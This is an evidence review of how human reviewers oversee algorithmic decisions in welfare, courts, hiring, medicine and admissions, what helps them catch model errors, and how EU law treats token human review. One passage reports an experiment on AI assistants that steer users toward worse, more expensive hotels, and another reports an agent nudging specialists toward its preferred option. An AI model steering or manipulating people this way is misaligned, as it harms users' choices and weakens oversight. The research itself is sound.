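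This kind of error is easier to find than one in the records themselves, because the correct facts were available in another window. Screeners also did little to correct exaggerated scores outside the highest range. They declined to investigate about a third of all cases labelled mandatory. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, so most of the labels they rejected were probably correct too. Those decisions were not necessarily wrong, since a screener is supposed to consider what the caller said and how many investigators are free. But the screeners' overrides were only loosely related to the fault.

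De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research on a similar accident in Maryland that had a different result. Human errors had distorted some sentencing recommendations, and judges tended to discount those that were too high but follow those that were too low for violent offences. Reviewers may look hardest for the mistake they fear most, which would be missing a child at risk at the hotline and imposing an excessive sentence in court. Neither study tested this explanation.

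The screeners may also have made the results fairer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the same hotline by Cheng and colleagues. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases led to an investigation was 20 per cent for the algorithm alone and 9 per cent after screeners used their judgement. This is encouraging if the algorithm exaggerated the risk to Black children, for instance because their families appear more often in public records. But if some of those children were in real danger, the smaller gap could also mean that fewer of them got help.

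### Judges and risk scores

American judges often see a risk score before they decide on bail, and they depart from it freely. In the Dane County trial, the first randomised field trial of such scores, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, or about 75 per cent in the trial researchers' own analysis. Most of this agreement would have occurred anyway, since decisions matched the recommendation almost as often when the judge had not seen it. Showing judges the recommendation had no significant effect on errors, and this held across gender and race.

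Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance among judges. This usefully qualifies the experiments with radiologists and teachers, but the evidence comes from a few tools, nearly all American. Judges who avoid over-reliance may also still override the tools poorly.

The review describes a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict whether defendants would misbehave if released, mainly by failing to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They tended to be too lenient towards high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and too harsh towards low-risk people who faced a serious one. This suggests that many judges gave too much weight to the current charge, which was also available to the model.

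The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The model kept the regular patterns in their decisions but dropped the unpredictable variation between cases. If that variation had mostly come from useful private knowledge, dropping it should have made the decisions worse, so a good part of the variation in these judges' decisions was probably noise.

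Judges vary widely around the average. Angelova and colleagues examined 62 of them and found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. To find out why, they collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. These facts helped predict the better judges' decisions but not the other judges' decisions. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

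Both groups therefore used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges picked facts that mattered. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say this finding is only suggestive because there were so few judges. Even so, a court can't tell which group a judge belongs to from the judge's override rate or from how many extra facts the judge mentions.

Rambachan, analysing the same bail data as Kleinberg, estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's only where those mistakes occur would improve the results. The effect of replacing every decision is less certain and depends on how one weighs unnecessary detention against crime. This fits the finding about the better judges, since an algorithm that decided every case would discard their good overrides along with other judges' bad ones.

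### Who benefits when judges depart from a score

The clearest evidence on race comes from sentencing in Virginia rather than from bail. Stevenson and Doleac found that a convicted person's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the judge departed from the tool's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the first three were associated with more lenient sentences, whereas Black people received longer ones.

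These departures should be judged differently. Lee and colleagues report that Virginia's judges were lenient towards young people despite their high risk scores. A young person may well be more likely to reoffend, but many people also consider youth a reason for mercy. A judge who shortens a sentence for that reason isn't making a prediction, so the override isn't an error just because the person later reoffends. No comparable principle could justify giving someone a longer sentence because they are Black. The correlation doesn't prove that race caused the longer sentences, since judges see facts that researchers don't, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group.

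Overrides can widen a racial gap. A bail reform in Kentucky used risk scores to set a default decision, which judges could override. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Albright's study of the reform found judges overrode the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Lee and colleagues add that the study compared these defendants with similar white defendants and that the overrides led to harsher conditions.

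The gap also grew because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Suppose the tool recommends release for 1,000 people in each of two counties (all figures invented). In the first county, 800 of them are white and 200 are Black, and judges follow the recommendation 90 per cent of the time. In the second, 400 are white and 600 are Black, and judges follow it 60 per cent of the time. Judges would release 960 of the 1,200 white defendants, or 80 per cent, but only 540 of the 800 Black defendants, or 68 per cent. This gap would appear even if no judge treated the two groups differently, so checking each judge separately would not reveal it.

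### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also trust an output more or less depending on whom it concerns. Researchers tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in total. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

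In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

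The third experiment, conducted with civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect could equally be weaker among officials or less reliable than the second experiment implied. Selective adherence is a real possibility, but the evidence for it is mixed.

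If it does occur, decisions can be discriminatory in practice even when the model is wrong equally often about both groups, because reviewers would overturn fewer of the mistakes that harm the group they already expected to do badly. This could happen even if reviewers often overrode the model, since they could still choose the wrong cases.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports a related result from an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. An officer who relies on intuition in this way will catch a wrong output if his intuition is right, but he will also reject a correct output that contradicts a prejudice and accept a wrong one that agrees with it.

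### Overseers of a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers stop a model from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. Some received advice from a generic AI system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair.

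Participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system from discriminating. Advice from the fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but not nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI system as without one, so the fair system's advice had to counteract any biases they already had.

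It is not surprising that overseers failed to tell the two systems apart, since discrimination is visible mainly across many decisions. This agrees with the American hiring experiment. The European experiment also found that redesigning the model improved gender equality, which oversight had not done. This is some of the better evidence for ethics by design, although the nationality result shows that a fair model does not guarantee fair decisions when people make the final choice.

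Participants had another reason besides bias for tolerating unfair advice. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the European Commission. A bank employee who thinks her job is to avoid bad loans, for example, may not want to correct a recommendation that is unfair but seems profitable. The Commission also sees a need for guidance on when to override.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), which worked on the project, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim follows from the results, but the second is more speculative. Overseers were equally willing to follow both systems, which shows that they let discrimination through, not that they increased it.

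### When reviewers barely respond to the score

If reviewers pay little attention to a model, its errors can't do much damage. Lee and colleagues found something like this in a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely the university was to admit an applicant. The models used the same inputs and methods but slightly different training data. They were about equally accurate overall but scored more than 70 per cent of applicants differently.

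For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer would see. This let them measure the effect of a more favourable score without knowingly giving anyone a score from a worse model. On average, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

The officers had essays, recommendation letters and knowledge of the university's priorities, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. In these conditions, reviewers can apparently keep arbitrary variation in the score out of their decisions. But there is no correct answer to whether a university should admit someone, so the experiment can't show whether the officers chose well. A reviewer who never looked at the score would pass this test perfectly but miss any useful information the score contained. The setting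 matters too, since a highly selective university refuses most applicants whichever score they have.

The harm of disregarding a good model is easier to see in medicine, where experts can agree on a diagnosis. Doctors use ultrasound to assess aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 scans with and without an AI system. A panel of experts had classified 100 of the scans as severe, and the system marked all 100 as highly likely to be severe.

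Without the system, the cardiologists missed severe disease in 103 of 500 readings of these scans (20.6 per cent). With it, they missed severe disease in 81 of 500 (16.2 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. In each of those 81 readings, the system had indicated the right diagnosis and the cardiologist decided otherwise.

Most of the cardiologists' errors concerned patients with a very narrow valve but only a modest difference in pressure across it. Doctors usually expect a large pressure difference in severe cases, so these patients lacked one of the standard signs. The AI system looked instead for the pattern of other measurements that tends to accompany severe disease. It had only the measurements, while the cardiologists could also see the images, but they misread the measurements and still did worse.

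The cardiologists had some reason for caution. The system also marked 18 of the 50 moderate cases as probably severe, so 15 per cent of its warnings in this sample were wrong by the experts' standard. The share would be higher in ordinary practice, where far fewer than half of patients have severe disease. Echo IQ, which makes the system, sponsored the research, employs one of the authors and paid consulting fees to two others. The main result is more credible because it was disappointing for the sponsor. The suggestion that doctors should learn to trust the system more deserves less weight, because it suits the sponsor and rests on only five readers from one hospital. An analysis that left out the reader whose accuracy worsened found a significant improvement, but the researchers decided to exclude that reader after seeing the results.

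### How strong the evidence for an override must be

It is harder than it sounds to be right in more than half of one's overrides. If a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a reviewer who overrides it at random will be right only 10 per cent of the time. A good override needs evidence that raises the probability of an error from 10 per cent to more than 50. With *e* for the model's error rate, Bayes' rule gives the condition

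P(evidence | output wrong) ÷ P(evidence | output right) > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The evidence must be at least 9 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones if the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and about 32 times as common if it is wrong in 3 per cent. (This treats both kinds of error as equally harmful.)

Suppose that a benefit model recommends refusals and 10 per cent of them are wrong. A payslip that contradicts the recorded income turns up in 45 per cent of the wrong refusals and 1 per cent of the correct ones, which makes it 45 times as common among the wrong ones. A caseworker who overrides the model whenever she finds such a payslip will be right 83 per cent of the time. Now suppose that 60 per cent of wrongly refused claimants sound sincere on the telephone, as do 40 per cent of those correctly refused. Sounding sincere is only 1.5 times as common among the wrongly refused,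 and a caseworker who overrides the model whenever a claimant sounds sincere will be right only 14 per cent of the time. Both caseworkers use facts that the model lacked, and both may feel that they are exercising judgement.

The correct records in Allegheny County and the aggravating circumstances that the better judges noticed are like the payslip. An out-of-state address is more like the sincere voice.

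Review is noisy when two reviewers receive the same file and only one overrides the model. If only two decisions are possible, one reviewer must be wrong, and the difference can't come from the claimant. Review is biased when reviewers demand stronger evidence for some people than for others, even if every override is correct. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 50 claimants in each of two groups. Caseworkers accept an explanation by telephone from the first group and correct 30 of the refusals, but they ask the second group for documents and correct only 15. If they make no new errors, the total number of wrongful refusals falls from 100 to 55, but the groups no longer have equal numbers, with 20 in the first and 35 in the second.

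## Which changes to the review help reviewers catch errors?

An organisation can change the point at which reviewers see the model output, the information that comes with it, the cases they receive, and the time and authority they have. These changes can affect both the catch rate and the false override rate, but many experiments measure only one of them, and some popular remedies are supported mostly by argument rather than experiments.

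### Judging before seeing the model output

In judge-first review, a caseworker reads the file, records a decision to pay, and only then learns that the model recommends refusal. This should help reviewers catch more errors because they can't anchor on an output they haven't seen, and because the disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Researchers classify the procedure as cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer.

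Earlier results were encouraging. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, and de Jong and colleagues reported in 2025 that deliberately incomplete explanations can too. The EDPS also suggests that withholding the system's output until the reviewer has decided can reduce automation bias, and notes that some radiology departments encourage this.

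In a stricter test published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues examined what happens when a good system gradually fails. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They believed the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations. A randomly chosen half saw the recommendation before hearing the sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

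The recommendations were right for 90 per cent of the sounds in the first block of ten, then 60, 50 and 0 per cent in the next three blocks. In the last block, the picture on screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52 per cent and the other group 65 per cent. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the scores in that block also show how often participants caught the system's errors. The judge-first group's initial answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, and in the last block they were more accurate than its final answers. Some participants must therefore have recorded the right diagnosis and then changed it to the system's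 wrong one.

Only 12.5 per cent of participants, three people in each group, reported the decline unprompted, and 37.5 per cent did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. This is striking because anyone who notices that a system is always wrong about a yes-or-no question can get the right answer by choosing the opposite.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. Participants' confidence in their initial answers had dropped by the third block, while their trust in the system did not drop until the fourth. This is more direct evidence for that mechanism than the earlier studies offered, because the same people rated both confidence and trust. But the analysis was exploratory, and after the recommendation both ratings fell by less than half a point on a five-point scale.

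The experiment gives stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the groups in the last block runs from roughly −2 to +27 percentage points. Many participants were still students, and none of the participants had a patient to examine or any other clinical information. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to the result in the last block, and the mismatched pictures make it hard to tell what caused it. Real systems also rarely drop from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

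Judge-first review can also help hospitals detect a failing system, whether or not reviewers stick to their first answers. Suppose physicians are right 75 per cent of the time on their own (an invented figure) and their errors are unrelated to the system's. Their first answers would agree with those of a system that is 90 per cent accurate in 70 per cent of cases, but if the system were always wrong, they would agree in only 25 per cent. A hospital that tracked this agreement would notice the failure even if none of its physicians did. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a doctor under time pressure. They add that judging first may help to preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes longer.

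Cognitive forcing was also disappointing in *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tested warnings about AI assistants that steer people towards bad choices. Half of the people without warnings chose a hotel that was worse rated and more expensive, compared with 13 per cent of those warned at the relevant moment. The warnings significantly reduced compliance with the assistant's recommendations only without cognitive forcing. Choosing a hotel is very different from reviewing a benefit claim, but the result is another reason not to assume that an extra step improves a decision.

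### Written explanations

An explanation could raise the catch rate by exposing a flaw in the model's reasoning, or lower the false override rate by showing why a surprising output is correct. But a fluent explanation could also persuade the reviewer whether or not the output is right.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), a Harvard Business School team, ran an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide whether 48 health equity proposals should pass the first round of a competition. Participants made some decisions without AI. For others, they saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, either alone or with a written rationale.

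Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. A rationale made them 12 points more likely to follow the AI's objection when it was a matter of opinion, but made no significant difference when it concerned a fact. Screeners who clicked more on the factual objections also overrode them more often, particularly when the AI gave a rationale. A rationale may therefore help screeners who are already checking, though those who clicked more may already have had doubts.

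*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 3,002 decisions from the experiment, found that screeners with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations. Both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone, but the group given rationales did no better than the group given only recommendations.

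*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a more recent version of the research, is less favourable to explanations. It reports that only the bare recommendations improved decisions. The rationales led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and made them less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. The versions differ on whether AI with rationales was better than no AI, but agree that the rationales increased compliance without improving decisions more than a bare recommendation did. Decisions in this experiment were judged against the panel's opinion, which is less certain than a benefit claimant's income.

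Other experiments had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) found that written explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions, and that making the explanations more persuasive had no meaningful effect on accuracy. EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong antidepressant recommendations significantly reduced the accuracy of treatment choices when the recommendations came with simple, limited explanations.

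A small overall gain can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

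One reason may be that people read the explanation instead of the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked users' eye movements as they considered AI advice on staff rotas. When the screen showed an explanation, users looked at it more and at the rota less, although they accepted about as many suggestions as before.

Making explanations optional has a different drawback, because reviewers may skip them. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acting as loan officers often chose not to see why an AI system rated one applicant as riskier than another. They skipped the explanation more often when their bonus depended on repayment, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating.

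### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations seem to help more when they reduce the work of finding an error. Research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by EDPS, suggests that people benefit most from explanations when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and they have an incentive to be accurate. Hard tasks take more work to redo, so an explanation that makes the answer easier to check saves more effort.

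For example, a model's refusal might come with the explanation that "the claimant's financial circumstances are inconsistent with eligibility". A caseworker has to go through the whole file to test this. If the explanation instead states that the model used a monthly income of £1,900 from a payslip on page 12, she can check the figure on that page. Suppose a full check takes 20 minutes and this one takes 5. In a seven-hour day, she could fully check 21 files, or do the shorter check on all 40 files on her desk. The shorter check helps only if the payslip actually determined the output, and she could still miss a newer payslip on page 30.

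Reviewers can also be shown the case against an output alongside the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for a language model's answers. People accepted both right and wrong answers more often when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written after the answer. Only arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is more valuable than a higher catch rate alone.

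### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Routing means letting the model decide the cases it handles well and sending the rest to reviewers. It gives reviewers more time for each case and prevents false overrides among the outputs they never see. Computer scientists call methods that train a system to do this "learning to defer", meaning that the model defers to the person.

In the simplest version, the model gives each output a confidence score, and the office sends those below a threshold, such as the lowest-scoring 10 per cent, to a caseworker. More advanced methods also estimate how likely the caseworker is to be right. Suppose the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a claimant with irregular earnings, and the caseworker has a 90 per cent chance because she can call the employer. For a claimant with a complicated foreign pension, the model has a 60 per cent chance and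 she has a 55 per cent chance. The simple method would send her the pension case first because the model's confidence score is lower, while the advanced method would send her the earnings case because she is more likely than the model to get it right.

Both versions change which cases reviewers see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three routing methods on chest X-rays. The rarer class made up only about 3 per cent of the training data. When the methods sent 10 per cent of all X-rays to a person, they sent between 38 and 48 per cent of the X-rays in the rarer class. This may be sensible if the model is weakest on that class, but it means reviewers see far more of these cases than they would in a random sample.

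To see whether such a mix affects people's judgement, they asked 226 participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. All the images came from a pool that a routing method had referred to people. The proportion of smooth galaxies was 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the participant.

| Share of smooth galaxies shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
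|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 65% |

Participants did worse on whichever type was more common. Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the unbalanced groups, participants were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a longer run. A caseworker who has just approved twelve referred claims might similarly refuse the thirteenth because a refusal seems due.

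This explanation is tentative, and the participants were online volunteers who received no feedback. The difference in overall accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant in the researchers' model, although the effect on the more common type was clear. Telling reviewers that the referred cases are not a typical mix would be an easy precaution, but the experiment didn't test it.

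Routing also depends on technical choices that managers may never see. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, with eight set-ups. Accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. But a rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a person would have sent between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of outputs, depending on the set-up.

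With the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36 per cent of the outputs, which contained about two-thirds of the errors. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the rule flagged almost nothing and missed nearly all of the errors. This may be partly because Yorke's program sometimes took the score from a point before the model had given its answer. But an office could make the same mistake and would notice only that its reviewers had less to do.

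Comparing several set-ups and sending their disagreements to a person would not catch every error. For 191 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Yorke did not test reviewers, so the study shows which cases would reach them but not whether they would decide those cases correctly.

### Showing how certain the model is

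An organisation can show reviewers the confidence score so that they know which outputs to check more carefully, as EDPS recommends, instead of using the score to route cases.

The most promising figures come from research by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 37.5 per cent of the AI's errors when they saw its confidence as a number and 16.2 per cent when they saw a written explanation. But the differences across the four kinds of support the researchers tested narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .055). The researchers later revised the paper to say that no single kind of support works everywhere.

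The score also has to be informative. In the set-up that wrote out its reasoning, Yorke's scores were close to 1 even for most of the labels that the coders considered wrong, so showing the scores would have falsely reassured reviewers. An overall accuracy figure can also mislead. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the claim of 96 per cent accuracy led participants to keep trusting a system that had begun to fail.

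### Practising on errors and rewarding accuracy

An office can use seeded errors both to measure the catch rate and to teach reviewers what a wrong output looks like. EDPS cites research showing that people who experience a system's failures during training are less prone to automation bias. It advises showing reviewers examples of wrong recommendations and telling them which kind of error does more harm.

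Airport security software known as Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage during real work and immediately shows the screener whether she noticed them. Adding deliberate errors to case files in the same way should help reviewers catch rare errors. Research that Pesenti and colleagues cite found that people miss more targets when targets make up no more than 10 per cent of what they look at. If a model is wrong in 30 of 1,000 cases, an office could add 80 files with deliberate errors, which would raise the share of wrong outputs to about one in ten and the workload by 8 per cent. This might also make reviewers suspicious of correct outputs, so the office should measure false overrides before and after the change.

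Larger experiments support paying people for accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and were almost twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and answered more accurately. They also said they didn't know more often, though still much less often than people without AI.

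This supports rewarding accuracy rather than speed, and letting a caseworker mark a file as "unsure" and pass it on. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments can't show whether the reward would also make people reject good advice. Before an office could reward accuracy, it would have to learn which decisions were correct, which is much easier with quiz questions than with benefit claims.

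### Adding a second reviewer

The four-eyes principle requires a second person to check a decision. EDPS describes a sequential version, in which the second person sees the first reviewer's decision, and a parallel version, in which the two decide independently. The parallel version should reduce anchoring on a colleague's judgement.

What happens when the two disagree matters a great deal. The reviewers in the earlier example caught 40 per cent of wrong outputs and wrongly changed 2 per cent of correct ones. If two such people review every case and their errors are unrelated, the number of errors per 1,000 cases would be:

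| Rule | Model wrong in 10% of cases | Model wrong in 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 30 |
| One reviewer | 78 | 37 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 72 | 49 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 84 | 26 |

With the weaker model, letting either reviewer override works better than requiring both to agree, because there are many errors to catch. With the stronger model, letting either reviewer override adds too many false overrides, and results improve on the model alone only if both reviewers must agree. An office that buys a better model might therefore also need to change its override rule.

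These figures are calculations, and real reviewers' errors are often related. The office's choice of reviewers also matters. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts deferred to AI advice on skin cancer even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. A second reviewer who couldn't judge the case alone may catch few additional errors.

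### Time, authority and equal effort

Protected time means that reviewers can finish a proper check without missing a target. EDPS points out that the time they need depends on the question. It takes a moment to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Staff had no protected time in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayments from welfare recipients. They were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without a proper review.

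Authority to reject the system's output should help reviewers who already suspect an error. Polish job centre staff were formally allowed to change an unemployed person's profile, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. To help reviewers use their authority, an employer could promise not to punish reasonable overrides that turn out to be mistaken, and judge mistaken acceptances by the same standard.

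Equal effort means accepting an output takes as much work as rejecting it. The Home Office's IPIC tool makes accepting easier by requiring reasons only for rejections, and the EDPS mentions that operators of other systems may also have to explain a rejection. An office could ask for a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output, or it could stop requiring reasons for rejections and have someone discuss a random sample of decisions with the reviewer.

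Asking reviewers for reasons doesn't guarantee that they think independently. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent that leaned towards one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The specialists chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of their analytical decisions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A benefit office would learn more by asking a caseworker which document she checked than why she agreed with the system.

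### Ranking the remedies

The ranking below reflects how good the evidence is that each remedy reduces errors, not how much it would help if it worked.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explanations that are quick to check or argue both sides | Experiments in which people relied on AI more selectively | Little evidence from real offices |
| 2 | Rewarding accuracy | Large experiments with more accurate answers | The AI was always wrong, so false overrides are unknown |
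| 3 | Routing uncertain cases | Scores can pick out many of the errors | Depends on the set-up; an unusual mix of cases can mislead reviewers |
| 4 | Judge-first review | Earlier positive results, but no benefit in Schlicker and colleagues | May depend on the task |
| 5 | Displayed uncertainty | One suggestive comparison | Not statistically significant |
| 6 | Training with seeded errors | Supporting research cited by EDPS | Size of the benefit unclear |
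| 7 | Second reviewer, protected time, authority and equal effort | Mainly reasoning and failures in real systems | No controlled comparison of the whole measure |

Persuasive written rationales are not in the table because several experiments found that they increase agreement with the model without making decisions more accurate.

Time and authority rank low in the table only because researchers have rarely tested them separately, but the other remedies depend on them. A Cigna doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't judge it before seeing the system's recommendation or check an explanation, and a Polish job centre worker whose manager forbids changes to the system's results can't use her training. An office should therefore provide both time and authority before paying for any higher-ranked remedy, even though the evidence for them is weaker.

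## What do laws and AI developers require of human review?

Some laws require organisations to give reviewers the authority and training that many reviewers lack. Others apply only when no person took part in a decision, which gives an organisation a reason to add a reviewer even if that reviewer changes nothing. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide when a reviewer counts as having taken part in a decision.

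### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit normally has such an effect. An organisation can still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

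Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a human reviewer takes a decision outside the article only if she has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data. Suppose a lender's software refuses 500 applications a day and an employee clicks "confirm" on each. The employee meets neither condition, so the refusals still count as solely automated decisions.

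The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Accepting that argument would have left her with little protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as the decision-maker. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

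An organisation therefore can't assume that having a person at the end of the process exempts the earlier steps from Article 22. But the judgment leaves unclear how strong the reliance on those steps has to be for Article 22 to apply, and a high acceptance rate alone can't settle that question.

### The Uber cases

Dutch courts examined what reviewers had done. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, and said its staff had investigated them. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021. In a parallel case described by van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), the court ordered Ola, a similar company, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. A month later the court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of British drivers within a week, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021)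 reports. This was a default judgment in which Uber presented no defence, so it gives little guidance on what makes a review genuine.

The more important ruling came on appeal in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts for fraud and notified them without any personal contact, according to a case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber told them the decision was final, as the law firm BDK Advokati recounts in *Uber judgment*. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that a human had been in the loop and found that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. It also couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

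In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

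This is a weaker precedent on token review than the size of the fine suggests. A regulator imposed the fine, Uber has appealed, and there was no human review whose quality had to be judged. The finding also does not contradict Uber's claim in court that staff had investigated fraud, because the court case concerned final deactivations for fraud and the fine covers only temporary ones. Uber says that people are now involved in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026).

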